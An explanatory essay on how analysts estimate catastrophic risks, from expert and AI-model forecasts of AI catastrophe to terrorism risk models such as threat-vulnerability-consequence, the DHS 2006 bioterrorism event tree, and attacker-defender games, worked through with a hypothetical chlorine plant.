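The question format and the use of means probably raised the MIT figures further. The experts divided their probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Someone with no idea might put 20% on each level, which is nearly as high as the panel's highest figure for catastrophe. A few alarmed respondents can also pull up a mean. If nine experts say 0.1% and one says 50%, the mean is 5.1% and the median is 0.1%.

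Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the 18 categories as 18 separate chances of disaster. If the categories were independent and each had a probability of 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. But the categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helps somebody make a biological weapon could belong under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". If a single catastrophe would usually count in many categories, the overall probability might not be far above 21.5%. The researchers did not ask the experts to estimate this overall probability. When they asked the experts to assume that governments and companies took cost-effective precautions, the number of categories above 10% fell from 18 to five.

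Panels can disagree even when they answer the same question. In the tournament that Hadshar describes, experts and superforecasters deliberated and tried to persuade each other from June to October 2022. The experts still put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the superforecasters put it at 0.38%. The experts' estimate may have been higher because they knew more, or because people worried about AI were more likely to join. Effective altruism is a movement that pays much attention to extinction risks, and 42% of the experts had attended its meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

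Even organisations that specialise in elicitation can misdescribe their own questions. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise *Introducing LEAP*, its first report on its standing panel, after readers noticed that it had misinterpreted a question asking panellists to predict the panel's later judgement.

### AI models as forecasters

In September 2026 the Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which puts similar questions to AI models every week. It uses four leading models: GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Each model searches the web, reads sources and submits probabilities with a short rationale, as Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) explains. The Institute reports the unweighted median of the four. For an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity, the first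 results were:

| Period | AI models | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | – |
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The Institute also asked each model to assume faster progress in AI capabilities over the next six months, at the 75th percentile of the model's own forecast. Under this assumption, the forecast probability of a catastrophe by 2030 was 1.42 times as high.

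Models can answer hundreds of questions without tiring, so AIRO can show how estimates change from week to week. But the four models are not independent, because they come from two companies, were trained on much of the same text, and can find the human panel's forecasts online. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among four independent experts, just as two pumps that share a power supply are less reliable than two with separate supplies.

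*Scalable Delphi* (2026) similarly compared probability estimates from panels of AI models with earlier ones from human cybersecurity experts, on the narrower question of whether somebody could develop malware with help from AI models of varying ability. One model, Opus 4.1, ranked the tasks in the same order as the humans, but its estimates were systematically higher and differed from one human panel's by an average of 12.8 percentage points.

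The Forecasting Research Institute's main argument for trusting AI forecasts is their accuracy on ForecastBench, its benchmark of questions about events whose outcomes are soon known. Some of the questions are based on a database of armed conflicts. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. The Institute acknowledges that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and extrapolates from them to make the comparison.

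Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated, although teamwork and updating are a large part of their method. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an obvious interest in the matter. But it also points out that one older model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown, so a high score may reflect copying. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that none of the 527 human and AI forecasters on the benchmark had clearly beaten the market price. There is no market price of comparable quality for the probability that civilisation will end.

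### Whether the numbers mean anything

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody has a validated method for estimating p(doom), the probability that AI will wipe out humanity. They published the essay in 2024 and reposted it in 2026 because they thought the estimates had become no more rigorous.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways a forecaster could justify such a number. The first is to count similar past events, as an insurer does with car crashes. But animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents are almost no help in predicting whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The second is to calculate the probability from a theory. This works for asteroid impacts, which are purely physical events, but there is no comparable theory of AI development.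 The third is subjective judgement, and they see no reason why a government should restrict people's freedom based on a guess it cannot explain to them.

They object to some forecasts, not to forecasting in general. Narayanan advises the Institute's expert panel and considers it extremely valuable. Their argument is strongest against estimates of extinction risk. It is somewhat weaker against estimates of the chance of an event that kills 50 people, because industrial accidents and cyberattacks offer at least some precedents.

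One reply, which Narayanan and Kapoor quote from Tetlock, is that seemingly unique events usually belong to some broader class. For example, no country had left the eurozone by 2015, but many had withdrawn from international agreements. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that even such political events are far less unusual than extinction by AI, and that is hard to deny.

A forecaster could rank among the best in the world on other questions and still be wrong by a factor of ten about the probability of a catastrophe, because the usual measure of accuracy, the Brier score, barely changes with errors about rare events. The score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If an event has a true probability of 1% and a forecaster says 0.1%, the expected score worsens by 0.009², or about 0.00008. Saying 45% when the true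 probability is 50% worsens it by 0.0025, about 30 times as much.

Panels also make forecasts that people can check sooner. The median expert on the Institute's panel expects the FBI to report $25 billion in cybercrime losses for 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. The median expert also gives a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028. Inaccurate forecasts on such questions would count against the 0.3% estimate, though accurate ones would not validate it.

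So far, one such check suggests that the figure may be too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress. The same panel puts the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid.

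## Estimating the probability of an attack

Suppose the chlorine plant's security experts agree on a probability of 1 in 1,000 that somebody will try to open the outlet valve next year in order to release gas. The manager still doesn't know how dangerous this is, because the guards may stop the intruder, or the wind may carry the gas over empty fields. Security analysts therefore estimate three quantities and multiply them:

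risk = P(attack) × P(success given attack) × consequence

*Estimating Terrorism Risk* (RAND, 2005) calls the first factor the threat and defines it as the probability that somebody attacks a specific target in a specific way during a specific period. The second factor is the vulnerability, and the consequence is the average damage from a successful attack. Multiplying all three gives the expected loss per period. The analyst repeats the calculation for each type of attack, such as a truck bomb at the gate, and can add up the results if the risks are independent. They are not always independent, since a nuclear attack on a city, for instance, would change the risk to every other target within its range.

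### A worked example

An analyst can often estimate a site's vulnerability by following an intruder's route through it. *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection* (McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy, 2007) proposes a model in which guards must detect, reach and overpower the intruder, and a failure at any of these steps lets him through.

Suppose the intruder has to cross the plant's fence and then the yard around the tank. The alarm on the fence detects half of all intruders, and the guards reach 90% of those it detects. Cameras in the yard detect 80% of the rest, but by then there is less time, and the guards reach only 75% of them. The probability that the guards reach an intruder is

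0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.75

If the guards reach 75% of intruders and overpower 80% of those, they stop 60% of all intruders. Half of the remaining 40% force the valve, so the vulnerability is 0.2.

For the consequence, McGill and colleagues start from the greatest possible loss and reduce it. If a release could kill at most 1,000 people, but only a tenth of them are usually exposed and an evacuation saves half of those, the average is 50 deaths. The risk is then

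0.001 × 0.2 × 50 = 0.01 deaths per year

Kaplan and Garrick's objection to such products also applies here. The average of 50 hides the difference between a quiet morning and the day of the town's summer fair. RAND accepts that averages can misrepresent extreme events, but uses them because estimates of the worst outcomes depend even more on the analyst's assumptions.

### Why the threat is the hardest term

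The manager can test the alarms and stage a break-in. Engineers can calculate how a gas cloud spreads, and armed forces have spent decades studying what weapons do to people and buildings. Analysts assess the threat using intelligence, history and expert judgement, but RAND thinks these support only crude estimates.

A threat requires both the intent and the capability to do harm. By this definition, an angry employee without access to the equipment is not a threat, and neither is a contented employee with access. People who plan attacks try to hide their intent and capability, and the authorities may not know that some groups exist. In *Quantitative Terrorism Risk Assessment*, Woo, who worked for the modelling company Risk Management Solutions (RMS), recalls Einstein's remark that nature may be subtle but is not malicious, and adds that terrorists are both.

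The two estimates can also be wrong by different amounts. The plant's estimated vulnerability of 0.2 can be too low by a factor of five at most, because no probability exceeds 1. The estimated threat of 1 in 1,000 could be too low or too high by a factor of 100, and after a year without an attack the manager would still have almost no evidence of which. The threat may also change when the manager improves the defences.

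### Counting past attacks

The most obvious source for estimating the threat is a database of past attacks. Suppose a database lists five attacks over 20 years on a group of 10,000 chemical plants, or one attack per 40,000 plant-years. Applying this rate to the chlorine plant assumes that the plant is about as attractive to attackers as the average one, which may be wrong if it has just dismissed three technicians.

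The analyst also has to check which attacks the database includes. If it lists only attacks that released gas, the rate already includes the probability of success. Multiplying that rate by the vulnerability of 0.2 would then make the estimated risk five times too low.

The deadliest attacks are very rare, so statisticians extrapolate from smaller ones. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2012) used a database of 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2007 to estimate how likely it had been that at least one attack in those 40 years would kill as many people as the attack on New York on September 11, 2001. That attack killed 2,749 people according to the database, and the next largest killed about 500.

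For attacks that killed at least ten people, the number of deaths x roughly followed a power law:

p(x) ∝ x^(−2.4)

Under this formula, the probability of an attack with at least x deaths is proportional to x^(−1.4), so attacks that kill at least 1,000 people are about 25 times rarer than attacks that kill at least 100. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. If the probability instead halved with every ten additional deaths, the larger attacks would be about 10^27 times rarer.

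Clauset and Woodard removed the New York attack from the data so that it could not influence the estimate of its own probability. They then drew 10,000 random samples from the remaining attacks, fitted a curve to each sample, and averaged the results. When the curve was a power law, the probability that any one deadly attack would be as large as the one in New York was about 0.000027. Over 13,274 attacks, this implies an expected 0.36 attacks of that size, and a probability of about 30% that there would be at least one.

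Other curves fitted the data about equally well but gave different answers:

| Curve fitted to the larger attacks | Probability of at least one, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, starting at ten deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, starting point estimated from the data | 35% | 18–67% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |

Clauset and Woodard summarise these results as 11–35%, but that range covers only the central estimates. The intervals run from 6% to 67%, and the central estimate rose to 56% when they modelled each type of weapon separately. Their main conclusion, that an attack of this size was not a statistical outlier, holds under every curve, but the probability itself is uncertain by a factor of about five, even with more than 13,000 attacks in the data.

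Clauset and Woodard's forecast for 2012 to 2021 depends heavily on the number of attacks. With 400 deadly attacks a year worldwide, the three types of curve gave a 4–12% chance of another attack on the scale of September 11. With 2,000 a year they gave 19–46%, and with 10,000 a year 64–94%. Clauset and Woodard didn't estimate how likely each of these scenarios was. The recorded number had risen from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, so any of the three might have seemed possible. The forecast is also hard to test, because even at 2,000 attacks a year the curves gave a 54–81% chance of no such attack in the decade.

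*Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014), a reply in the same journal, points out that 11–35% over 40 years sounds ominous, while the equivalent daily probability of around 1 in 100,000 sounds harmless. It argues that neither period is a useful basis for interpreting the risk, and expresses doubt that history alone can predict such rare events. Clauset and Woodard themselves say it would be foolish to assume that the process behind the attacks stays the same over very long periods. Their data also reflect whatever governments did to prevent attacks at the time. The manager of a particular plant needs to know where an attack will happen, and a worldwide figure gives little indication of that.

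### Ranks and ratios

Intelligence analysts may find it easier to say that terrorists would prefer one target to another than to give either a probability. In Woo's model, experts sort cities into tiers and targets into classes, such as skyscrapers and bridges, according to how attractive they would be to al-Qaeda. With C for the city's tier and T for the target's class, the probability of choosing a target is then given by

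log P = a − b₁C − b₂T

Suppose the logarithms are to base 10, with b₁ = 0.3 and b₂ = 0.6. Each step down the list of cities then halves the probability of an attack, and each step down the list of targets divides it by four. A target one class below the top, in a city two tiers below the top, is therefore one-sixteenth as likely to be attacked as a top-class target in a top-tier city.

The experts gave only a ranking, so these ratios depend on how the modeller spaces the ranks. Woo uses Fechner's law from psychology, under which equal steps in perception correspond to equal multiples of the thing perceived. He then estimates b₁ and b₂ from past attacks and further expert judgement. Even a perfect ranking does not determine how many attacks to expect in total.

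A fixed budget can be divided using only relative risks. In 2004 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) gave $675 million to 50 urban areas to prepare for terrorism. According to RAND, its formula reportedly gave population a weight of nine, infrastructure six and threat three. If the department had overestimated every area's risk by a factor of ten, each would still have received the same share. But the department could not have used relative risks alone to judge whether $675 million was too much or too little.

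RAND compared simple ways of dividing the money among cities with estimates from RMS's model. Dividing it by population alone was hardly better than dividing it at random, and RAND preferred to use population multiplied by population density until better models were available. By that measure, Jersey City, with 609,000 people, has 128 times the risk of Las Vegas, with 1.56 million, largely because the official Las Vegas area includes a lot of desert. RMS was a partner in the RAND centre that published the study, so its model was not an entirely independent standard.

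### Insurance against attacks that have not happened

An insurer needs an absolute figure, since a premium has to cover the expected loss. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the September 11 attacks, commercial property and casualty insurers have to offer cover against terrorism, although their customers need not buy it, and the Treasury would pay part of the losses (InsureReinsure, *Congress moves to extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act until 2034*, 2026). Insurers therefore have to price kinds of attack that may never have happened.

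The programme has no losses for them to count. The sponsor of the House bill to extend it said there had never been a claim, as Legal Newsline's *House passes bill for insurers against acts of terrorism* (2026) reports. By the rule of three, about 24 years without a claim rule out only an average of more than one claim every eight years. The programme's latest extension runs out in December 2027. Both houses of Congress have passed seven-year extensions, and *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that the differences between them were still unresolved in late September.

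Insurers can use catastrophe models, as they do for earthquakes and hurricanes. The modeller simulates many possible attacks, gives each a frequency, and calculates the damage to the buildings that the insurer covers. Woo compares this to earthquake insurance, where an insurer can estimate how often its losses will exceed a given amount even though nobody can say when the next large earthquake will strike California.

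For the frequency, Woo describes a simple model with two states. While security is relaxed, large attacks succeed at a rate U. Each success makes the authorities tighten security, which prevents further large attacks until it lapses, at a rate V. The long-run frequency of successful attacks is

UV / (U + V)

Suppose an attack succeeds after an average of two years of relaxed security, and strict security also lasts two years on average. The two rates, U and V, are then both 0.5 per year, and there is one successful attack every four years on average. If the authorities keep security strict for four years instead, V falls to 0.25 and the average interval rises to six years. This model is more realistic than one with a constant rate, because one attack can affect the timing of the next. But someone still has to estimate U and V, and Woo acknowledges that any such calculation involves subjective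 probabilities, preferably from experts on terrorism. The frequency of attacks therefore remains largely a judgement, even though the damage calculations can rest on tested engineering.

### Attacks on computers

Attempts to break into computers are common enough that many companies can count them. A widely used method, Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), multiplies the number of attempts per year by the probability that an attempt succeeds and by the average loss. Suppose criminals try to break into the chlorine plant's office network 40 times a year, one attempt in 20 succeeds, and each success costs $50,000. The expected loss is

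40 × 0.05 × $50,000 = $100,000 per year

FAIR starts with the frequency of attempted attacks rather than a probability, so this number can be greater than one. An analyst can break it down into how often attackers come into contact with the system and how often they then decide to act. Vulnerability is the probability that an attacker's capability exceeds the strength of the defences. Analysts usually enter a range for each quantity and run thousands of random simulations to produce a distribution of annual losses.

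This method works best for routine crime. Most of the criminals behind the 40 attempts on the office network wanted money, so those attempts are of little use in estimating how often hackers will try to open the chlorine valve through the plant's control system. FAIR's calculation includes that frequency, but the manager still has to estimate it.

### The 2006 bioterrorism assessment

In 2006 DHS applied an event tree to bioterrorism on a very large scale. According to Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Background on Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), earlier assessments had concentrated on technical capabilities and worst cases, partly because intelligence was scarce. DHS instead tried to give a probability to every step of an attack, for each of 28 biological agents. It based the method on risk assessments of nuclear reactors, as National Academies' *Description and Analysis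 of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006* explains. The tree had 17 stages in six phases:

| Phase | Stages | What the branches represent |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | 1–4 | How often terrorists start an attack, and which target, agent and means of release they choose |
| Acquisition | 5–6 | How they obtain the agent, and whether the authorities stop them |
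| Production | 7–12 | How they produce and process it, and whether the authorities stop them |
| Transport and storage | 13–14 | How they move and store it, and whether the authorities stop them |
| Attack | 15–16 | Whether the authorities stop the attack, and whether further attacks follow |
| Response | 17 | Whether the authorities detect the release |

In theory, the tree could have had about a billion paths, or scenarios. Many ended early, for example because the terrorists failed to produce the agent, and the largest tree for a single agent had 192,928 scenarios.

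The probabilities came from experts, most of them at the Battelle Memorial Institute, a research contractor. They judged what the terrorists would choose to do and how likely the authorities were to stop them. Many answers depended on what had happened at earlier stages, so the tree needed thousands of judgements. The analysts turned each judgement into a probability distribution. For each agent, they drew 500 sets of probabilities from these distributions and solved the tree for each set. A separate model, also based largely on expert opinion, estimated how much of the agent would reach people and how many would die.

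If terrorists used a given agent, a typical scenario had a probability of about 1 in 10 billion and would have killed tens of thousands of people. At that probability, a scenario with 20,000 deaths would contribute two millionths of an expected death. The analysts added up these contributions for each agent and weighted the totals by the probability that terrorists would choose that agent. These weights could affect the results considerably, because the experts had put 80% of the probability on just three agents.

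DHS's main product was a ranking of the 28 agents by expected deaths, with a 5th and a 95th percentile for each. DHS divided all the figures by a constant, so that the averages added up to one, and did not publish the constant. The National Academies' committee pointed out that if better detectors and quarantines cut the expected deaths from every agent by two-thirds, none of the published results would change. Doubling the rate of attacks with every agent would not change them either. DHS had estimated how often terrorists would attack, but its readers could not recover the total risk from the ranking. The committee also objected to treating terrorists' decisions as random events.

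### Designing against a specified attacker

An analyst can avoid estimating P(attack) by assuming that the attack happens. Regulators do this for nuclear sites with a design basis threat, a description of the attackers that a site's defences must be able to defeat. The description includes the attackers' number, weapons and vehicles, and whether an employee helps them. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets the design basis threat for power plants and keeps the details secret. Mock attackers test each plant's guards at least once every three years.

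For the chlorine plant, this removes the 1 in 1,000 from the formula and leaves 0.2 × 50, or ten expected deaths per attempted attack. The manager can check the 0.2 with a staged break-in and does not have to guess a dismissed technician's intentions.

Choosing which attacker to plan for still requires a judgement about likelihood. A regulator who requires defences against five armed intruders, but not against 50, has presumably decided that 50 are too unlikely or too expensive to plan for. If 50 come, a site that meets every requirement may still be overrun, and the method gives no probability of that happening. It also gives the same result for a plant that terrorists have threatened and one that nobody has heard of. Because ten deaths per attempt is not an annual risk, the manager cannot compare it with the risk that the valve sticks open by accident.

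McGill and colleagues assess a target's vulnerability to every plausible attack, and the attack's consequences, before estimating its likelihood, so that the analyst does not overlook an attack merely because no intelligence points to it. An analyst can also start with deliberately pessimistic figures and drop any scenario whose risk is still acceptable.

The manager can similarly postpone estimating the likelihood of an attack by calculating how probable one would have to be to justify a particular precaution. Suppose an extra guard post costs $1 million a year and halves the vulnerability, which saves an average of five lives per attempted attack. If the manager is willing to spend up to $10 million to prevent a death, the post is worth $50 million per attempt, so it is worth its cost only if the probability of an attempt is at least 1 in 50 per year. The security experts estimated 1 in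 1,000, so the post is justified only if their estimate is too low by a factor of at least 20.

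## Attackers who observe, learn and choose

The calculation for the extra guard post assumed that the post would halve the intruder's chance of success and change nothing else. But an intruder who sees the post may choose another way in, wait for a better night, or give up. For several years after DHS finished its 2006 bioterrorism assessment, risk analysts argued about whether they could put a probability on an attack, as an engineer puts a failure rate on a pump, if attackers respond to defences.

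### The review of the bioterrorism assessment

DHS had asked the National Research Council to review the assessment. In 2008 the review committee objected mainly to how the event tree handled terrorists' decisions, such as which of the 28 agents to use. DHS had entered experts' probabilities for these decisions into the calculation. The committee wanted analysts to calculate these probabilities instead, by describing what the terrorists want, what they can do and what they can see of the defences, and then working out which attack would suit them best. It argued that experts' probabilities reflect past events, whereas terrorists look ahead and adjust their tactics to exploit any weakness they notice.

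The committee also objected to how the tree handled repeated attacks, because it thought every assumption in the model would change after the first attack. It reported mathematical errors and advised the government not to base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected it.

DHS (2008) rejected most of these criticisms in a reply to a draft of the review. It said that intelligence analysts had already considered terrorists' goals and reasoning when they gave their probabilities, and that one committee member had defended this possibility at a meeting. According to DHS, only one of the alleged mathematical errors was real. That error would have changed an absolute risk by a factor of two, but it cancelled out because DHS reported only relative risks. A simpler analysis DHS ran in parallel confirmed 75–80% of the ranking. This agreement is limited support, because both analyses could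 have relied on the same mistaken idea of what terrorists want.

DHS's better argument against the committee's preferred models was that they assume terrorists know which choices will cause the most harm. A biological attack involves many steps whose effects are hard to foresee, and even the government could not always predict the consequences after a decade of modelling. A realistic model would need to include what terrorists *believe* each attack would do, and DHS had no data on those beliefs.

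Both sides had a stake in the outcome. The committee's chair, Greg Parnell, and one of its members, Gerald Brown, had helped develop two of the models the committee recommended, and DHS was defending its own work.

### When threat and vulnerability rise together

Cox (2008) objected in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* that multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence ignores correlations among them. Such correlations can reverse a ranking of risks.

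Suppose the chlorine plant's vulnerability of 0.2 is an average of 0.05 by day, when many people are about, and 0.35 at night. A chemical warehouse across the river has a vulnerability of 0.3 at all hours. The threat is 1 in 1,000 per year at both sites, and a successful attack on either would kill 50 people on average. Multiplying the averages gives 0.01 deaths per year for the plant and 0.015 for the warehouse, so the manager of both would protect the warehouse first. But if attackers come only at night, the plant's risk is

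0.001 × 0.35 × 50 = 0.0175 deaths per year

and the plant is the more dangerous of the two.

An analyst can correct this mistake by estimating the chance of success at the time an attacker would choose. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) accepts that analysts can still multiply such conditional probabilities. Feedback is harder to handle, because changing the vulnerability can also change when attacks happen and perhaps how often. If the manager doubles the guard at night, for example, attackers may start coming by day. The review therefore calls the formula "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism, although it considers threat, vulnerability and consequence a sensible way to divide the problem.

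The review also quotes Norman Rasmussen, who had directed the Reactor Safety Study. In 1976 he warned that his method assumed failures were basically random, an assumption that was surely not valid for deliberate human action.

### The defence of attack probabilities

In 2010 Barry Ezell and four colleagues, including the manager of DHS's bioterrorism assessment, published a defence of the formula. Their central claim was that all probabilities are conditional on what we know at present, and that there is "no fundamental difference" in this respect between terrorists and natural or engineered systems (quoted in Brown and Cox, 2011, *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*).

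On one view, an attacker's ability to adapt is one more fact for experts to consider when they estimate the probability of an attack. A security expert who hears that the plant has dismissed another technician will raise that probability, just as an engineer who finds rust on the chlorine valve will raise the probability that it sticks, and both can use the same kind of probability. If the manager changes the defences, the experts can reconsider and give a new figure. The manager could even ask them in advance for one figure with the guard post and one without, and calculate the risk for each. Ezell and his colleagues claimed only that the expected loss was a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk.

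This account of what a probability means is hard to fault. It agrees with Kaplan and Garrick's view, in which the man with the rattlesnake in his mailbox could reasonably have called the risk low, given what he knew. But that judgment would have led him to put his hand in the mailbox, and the manager has to use the probability to decide where to put the guards. Brown and Cox therefore ask whether a probability based on the defender's knowledge leads to good decisions when the attacker knows something else.

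### What the attacker can find out

In Brown and Cox's main example, an attacker can carry out only one of two attacks, A or B. Both sides know that A has a 0.3 probability of success and B has a 0.6 probability. A successful attack on an unprotected target would kill a million people. The defender can protect one target heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or both targets lightly, which cuts the deaths at either to 200,000. The attacker wants only to succeed, so he picks whichever attack seems more likely to work.

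If the attacker cannot investigate beforehand, he picks B. With no protection, the expected number of deaths is 600,000. Protecting B heavily saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives, while splitting the protection saves 0.6 × 800,000 = 480,000, so the defender should concentrate on B.

Now suppose the attacker can find out whether B will work before he commits himself. There is a 60% chance that he learns it will, and he then attacks B and succeeds. There is a 40% chance that he learns it will fail, and he then tries A, which succeeds three times in ten. The two strategies now save

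protecting B: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives

splitting: (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3) × 800,000 = 576,000 lives

so the defender should split the protection. The defender's own knowledge of A and B is the same as before, and only the attacker's opportunity to learn has changed.

The attacker's research makes no difference if it cannot change his choice. Suppose it could change B's chance of success only to 0.8 or 0.4, and A's only to 0.25 or 0.35. The attacker would choose B whatever he found, so the defender should still concentrate on B.

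The formula gives the right answer if the analyst knows that the attacker could investigate B. The analyst would then enter an attack probability of 0.6 for B, with a success probability of 1, and an attack probability of 0.4 for A, with a success probability of 0.3. Someone who shares Ezell's view could defend the formula this way, and Brown and Cox agree that analysts can and should model what an attacker may learn. But an analyst has to know which research is possible before entering those figures, and experts who only say how likely each attack seems may never consider it.

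Ezell replied in a letter that intelligence analysts obviously consider terrorists' knowledge. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts cannot consider knowledge they do not have. Engineers also lack knowledge, for example about rust inside a pipe, but unlike rust, an attacker can look for the places that defenders failed to inspect.

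### Rankings that change the attacks

An attacker can also learn from the risk analysis itself. Brown and Cox imagine an attacker who sees a list of five possible attacks that experts have ranked from most to least likely. He avoids the top two because the defender is probably ready for them, and the bottom two because they are probably too difficult, so he carries out the third. The two attacks that the experts thought most likely then have a probability of zero, and any other ranking would have been wrong in the same way.

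A different attacker, unsure of his own abilities, might trust the experts and attempt the attack they rank as most likely to succeed. That attack would then happen because it was ranked first, so a randomly ordered list would have been just as accurate. The defender can avoid both outcomes by keeping the list secret, unless the defences based on it reveal what it contains.

An attacker with no list to read can still wait for a night when the target is more vulnerable. Suppose the chlorine plant's vulnerability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.4 each night. An attacker who waits until it exceeds 0.3 will wait four nights on average and succeed 35% of the time. One who waits until it exceeds 0.38 will wait 20 nights on average and succeed 39% of the time. The average vulnerability of 0.2 understates both attackers' chances. To estimate the chance of success, the analyst has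 to know how patient the attacker is.

Records of past attacks can mislead a defender for a similar reason. Brown and Cox give an invented record of 2,111 attacks by two groups:

| Attackers | Successes with attack A | Successes with attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

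B works better than A for both groups of attackers. In the bottom row, A seems to succeed four times as often as B only because the elite attackers have mostly used it, so a defender who sees only that row will protect against A. If the new defences drove everyone to B, and each group kept its current success rate with B, the overall share of successful attacks would rise from 29% to 49%.

The example is a little strained, because capable attackers would need a reason to mostly choose A, the attack that works less often for them. Perhaps A is cheaper. Ezell objected more broadly that toy examples do not prove that the proposed alternatives would work in a real terrorism analysis. Brown and Cox replied that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim, which is logically correct, but a manager cannot learn from one counterexample how often the formula gives bad advice in practice.

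### Working out the attacker's choice

The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* contains the review committee's proposals. Parnell's proposal converts DHS's event tree into a decision tree from the terrorists' point of view. Wherever the terrorists have a choice, the analyst replaces the experts' probabilities with the assumption that the terrorists take the option with the greatest expected damage. Events the terrorists don't control, such as police interception, keep their probabilities. The analyst works backwards from the end of the tree, because the best early choice depends on what will be possible later.

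In a small version for the chlorine plant, an intruder can either attack the valve, with a 0.2 chance of success and 50 deaths on average if the attack succeeds, or hijack a lorry that delivers chlorine, with a 0.5 chance of success and 12 deaths. The expected deaths are 10 for the valve and 6 for the lorry, so an intruder who wants to kill as many people as possible attacks the valve. The guard post would reduce the expected deaths from a valve attack to 5. The intruder would then switch to the lorry, and the post would save an average of four lives per attempt instead of the five in the earlier calculation.

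Other reactions are possible. An intruder who is interested only in the valve, and will not act with less than a 15% chance of success, would give up, because the post cuts his chance to 10%. One who wrongly believes that the lorry would kill 30 people expects 15 deaths from it and would choose it with or without the post. If the post costs $1 million a year and preventing a death is worth $10 million, as before, the probabilities that would justify it are:

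| Intruder's reaction to the post | Expected deaths, without and with the post | Probability of a planned attack per year that justifies the post |
|---|---|---|
| Still goes for the valve | 10 and 5 | 1 in 50 |
| Switches to the lorry | 10 and 6 | 1 in 40 |
| Gives up | 10 and 0 | 1 in 100 |
| Wanted the lorry anyway | 6 and 6 | None |

The experts' estimate was 1 in 1,000, so the manager should not build the post in any of these cases. The intruder's reaction would matter much more if the estimate were 1 in 70.

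The last row illustrates DHS's objection. The decision tree needs roughly the same data on damage and interception as the original assessment, but it predicts the intruder's choice correctly only if he shares the analyst's beliefs. It also doesn't estimate how often attacks begin, because Parnell's version drops that stage of the tree, so the manager still needs another source for the 1 in 1,000.

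Adversarial risk analysis considers a range of possible attackers instead of assuming a single one. The analyst assigns probabilities to different goals and beliefs, works out the best attack for each combination, and averages the results using those probabilities. Suppose the manager thinks there is a 30% chance that the intruder overestimates the lorry and a 70% chance that he judges it correctly. Without the post, an attempt then has a 70% chance of being aimed at the valve, and the expected number of deaths is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8. With the post, both kinds of intruder choose the lorry and the expected number falls to 6, so the post saves an expected 2.8 lives per attempt.

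These attack probabilities are outputs, as the committee wanted, but they depend on the 30%, which is another expert judgement. The method is still useful if experts know more about what attackers believe than about what attackers will do. The National Academies describe a related method, which is to solve a game many times with randomly varied payoffs and count how often each option is best. This keeps an analyst from overlooking a threat that is only slightly less serious than the worst one.

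### Games between defender and attacker

A decision tree can show how an attacker responds to one set of defences. To choose among many sets, an analyst can model both sides. In the model that Brown and his colleagues proposed to DHS, the defender first makes large investments that the attacker can see. The attacker then chooses the most damaging attack, and the defender limits the damage with whatever resources are in place. The defender looks for the investments that minimize the worst damage the attacker can do.

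In a variant of Brown and Cox's two-target example, the attacker cannot investigate, but sees the defences and wants to kill as many people as possible. If the defender protects A, the attacker chooses B and the expected number of deaths is 600,000. If the defender protects B, the attacker chooses A and the expected number is 300,000. If the defender splits the protection, the attacker chooses B and the expected number is 120,000. Splitting is therefore best against this attacker, whereas protecting B was best against the attacker who wanted only to succeed and so ignored the defences.

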